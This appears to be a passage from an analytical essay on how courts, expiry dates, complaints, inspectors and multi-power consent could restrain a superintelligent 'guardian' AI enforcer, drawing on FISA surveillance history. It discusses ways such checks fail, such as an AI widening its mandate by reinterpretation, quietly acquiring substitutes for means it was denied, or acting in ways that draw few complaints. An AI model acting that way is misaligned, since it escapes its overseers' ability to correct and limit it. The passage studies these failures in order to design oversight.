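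This works only if the power at 15 would let the authority lapse, and American legislators have found that hard to do. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Edward Liu, 2021) traces three surveillance powers that Congress created after the attacks of September 2001. One let investigators demand "any tangible thing" relevant to a terrorism or intelligence inquiry. Congress first set the powers to expire in 2005, then kept extending them. In 2013 the press reported that the National Security Agency was using the "tangible thing" power to collect phone records in bulk. All three powers lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress renewed them with new limits. They expired again in March 2020, and a year later Congress had still not revived them, although investigators could keep using them in older cases.

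Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* credits the 2015 reform to the combination of the expiry date and the disclosures by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. It notes that Congress had already renewed the power behind the phone records programme seven times.

Section 702 of the same surveillance law has a similar history. It lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, along with those of Americans who write to them. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012 without major changes, but added privacy protections in 2018 and 2024, after officials' errors and abuses came to light. Lauenroth points out that neither later renewal had the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A president who disliked the protections could therefore have blocked them if they had been in a separate bill, but vetoing a renewal would have risked losing the whole power.

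In April 2026, attempts to renew the law for five years and for 18 months both failed, according to Michigan Public (2026), and Congress extended it only to the end of the month. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports a second extension, to 12 June. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking Trump's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice, and it lapsed.

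The collection continued anyway. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a court authorizes it for a year at a time, and that each authorization can outlast the law. Companies that stop handing over messages risk fines of $250,000 a day. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the existing orders run until 17 March 2027. In November, senior Democrats wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met, while opponents held out for major reforms.

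Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates do more harm than good because they make harsh laws easier to pass but don't correct them later. Lauenroth replies that this confuses correlation with cause, and a crisis can indeed produce both harsh laws and expiry dates. Berman's account fits the years before 2013 well, but the limits imposed in 2015 and the expiry in 2020 count against it.

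Expiry dates would have the advantage that overseers can check them without understanding how an AI works, and a sincere AI would stop on that day if the text left no earlier authorizations in force. The other conditions look weaker. Lauenroth accepts that leaks, investigations and revealed abuses usually started the public debate, and an AI enforcer might have no human staff to leak information. The American government also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Countries that had depended on a guardian to prevent wars for thirty years would find it much harder to let its authority lapse.

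### What courts, complaints and budgets need

A court has to understand the reasons it reviews, but some questions require much less understanding than others. The German judges asked whether the European Central Bank had weighed the benefits of its bond purchases against the drawbacks. A superintelligence could answer such a question with ten thousand pages that no judge could fault. In *Lopez*, the US Supreme Court asked whether having a gun near a school was an economic activity, which a judge can decide without working out how gun crime affects insurance costs. Human judges could similarly distinguish approving a training course from seizing a weapon. They might therefore be able to limit the kinds of thing an AI does, even if they could not review its predictions.

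Express exclusions would work best as flat bans. "The enforcer may not control what scientists publish" is easier for a court to apply than a ban on disproportionate control. The exclusion would still need an outside interpreter, or the enforcer could narrow it, much as the EU's court narrowed the exclusion of pay to cover only "direct interference".

People can complain about an enforcer only if they know it has acted against them. Interpol's targets often find out when police arrest them. But if a guardian persuaded a supplier not to sell a machine to a biologist, the biologist might blame ordinary delays. An honest enforcer could well prefer such gentle methods because they upset fewer people, but they would also produce few complaints. The founders could require the guardian to notify everyone it affects, though suspects would then learn that it was watching them.

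Routine inspectors could get a complete record of an AI's actions, which no parliament has ever had of an agency's. But they would need help to read it, and could easily miss an important step among millions of harmless ones. Separating fact-finding from judgment has a similar problem. People could draw the conclusions, but if only the AI could gather and check the facts, their decision might become a formality.

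An enforcer's dependence on others restrains it only while it can't replace what they supply. The CTBTO, for example, can't build its own monitoring stations in Russia. But a night watchman AI that earned money in the world economy and designed its own machines might soon need nothing from the powers that founded it. A veto doesn't stop an enforcer that expands by reinterpreting its mandate, because the enforcer never puts the change to a vote.

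### Why the checks might fail together

Several of these weaknesses arise for the reason Rost identified, that overseers could no longer judge the AI's work for themselves. In a human institution, one check can make up for weakness in another, but with a superintelligence he expects explanation, questioning and punishment to weaken together.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three reviewers each miss one overstep in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same overstep in

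1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125

of cases, or 0.8 per cent. If they always miss the same ones, 20 per cent get through, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

Rost considers six requirements for an institution and expects only three to fail together in this way: legitimacy, accountability, and freedom from domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with others. Each of these requires people to understand, evaluate or contest the AI's decisions. The other three are the ability to correct or shut down the system, limits on its scope, and resilience. He thinks these would fail for separate reasons. Resilience, for example, would fail because any single enforcer is a single point of failure, however well people understand it.

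One objection is that Rost builds his conclusion into his premises by applying standards from democratic theory to a system defined as far beyond human understanding. He answers that the same standards give varied results for human institutions, so they are not rigged. That is a fair defence of the standards, but it doesn't show that an AI's reasons would be incomprehensible. Rost distinguishes incomprehensible reasons from merely opaque ones, which people could follow with the right tools. A 200-page judgment, for example, is hard to read, but a patient reader can follow it. He concedes that if an AI's decisions turn out to be merely opaque, better tools could change his assessment substantially.

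The argument also applies much better to courts and inspectors than to consent and expiry dates. A government can refuse an extension, or let one lapse, without evaluating the AI's reasons. But it would be deciding with incomplete information and might refuse something it badly needed.

### Three possible replies

Other AI systems could review the enforcer. Rost analyses only a single system but thinks any workable proposal would probably need several that check each other. For this to work, the systems would have to make different mistakes, but the five models He and colleagues tested all leaned towards broad readings. Neyman's night watchman also has a duty to stop comparably powerful AIs that are not aligned to it, so the founders would have to exempt the reviewers or accept weaker ones. Weaker reviewers could still be useful if their objections paused an action until people reviewed it.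 But in Yan's experiment, people approved nearly half of the excessive actions even though the AI reviewer had flagged all of them.

Limits on physical means depend less on anyone's understanding. The guardian could find weapons while national forces destroyed them, or each major power could control part of its equipment. Control should be spread because UNSCOM's reliance on one government for code-breaking let that government divert UNSCOM's work. Rost notes that nobody has yet demonstrated a technical barrier that would hold against a superintelligence. A sincere guardian would not try to break through one, but it might lawfully acquire substitutes for the means it was denied unless its mandate forbade that too. The limits must also leave the guardian able to act as a night watchman, which it could not do if it needed Russian troops to stop a Russian invasion.

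The founders could also restrict the guardian to matters with measurable outcomes, as Rost suggests. Everyone can see, for example, whether one country has invaded another. But a good outcome doesn't show whether the guardian did more than its job. A century could pass without engineered plagues whether the guardian had raided three laboratories or licensed every biologist on Earth. Overseers would also have to measure its intrusions, such as the number of searches and refused permits. Rost adds that only the AI might be able to tell whether such measures still reflected what people cared about.

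### The price of restraint

Strong safeguards can also stop an enforcer from doing what its mandate requires. The IAEA respected Iran's refusals and cannot say what happened to the country's enriched uranium. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions, but also 11 actions the task required.

Suppose a guardian has to ask five powers before it acts. Each power approves 90 per cent of justified requests and 30 per cent of unjustified ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. The share of requests that succeed then depends on how many powers must agree:

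| Consent needed | Justified requests approved | Unjustified requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| All five powers | 59% | 0.2% |
| Any three | 99% | 16% |
| Any one | Almost 100% | 83% |

Unanimity prevents nearly all the unjustified actions, but the guardian also fails to act in about four of every ten cases where it should. Requiring three powers to agree seems a good compromise only if their mistakes are not correlated, and Rost fears they will be. If all five judged every request identically, each row would show 90 and 30 per cent, and the extra votes would make no difference. In practice, unanimity would also block action when it is most needed, since a power planning an invasion would refuse permission to stop it.

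The founders could choose different safeguards for different actions. Waiting a year for permission to license laboratory equipment is much less dangerous than waiting a week to contain a pathogen. They might let the guardian seal a laboratory at once, but only for 72 hours unless a human panel extended the order. Like the Security Council's Ombudsperson rule, this would make continuing a measure harder than ending it. The panel might still renew the order out of habit, as Congress did with surveillance powers. Or it might fail to agree in time, and the guardian would have to reopen a laboratory it believed was still making a weapon.
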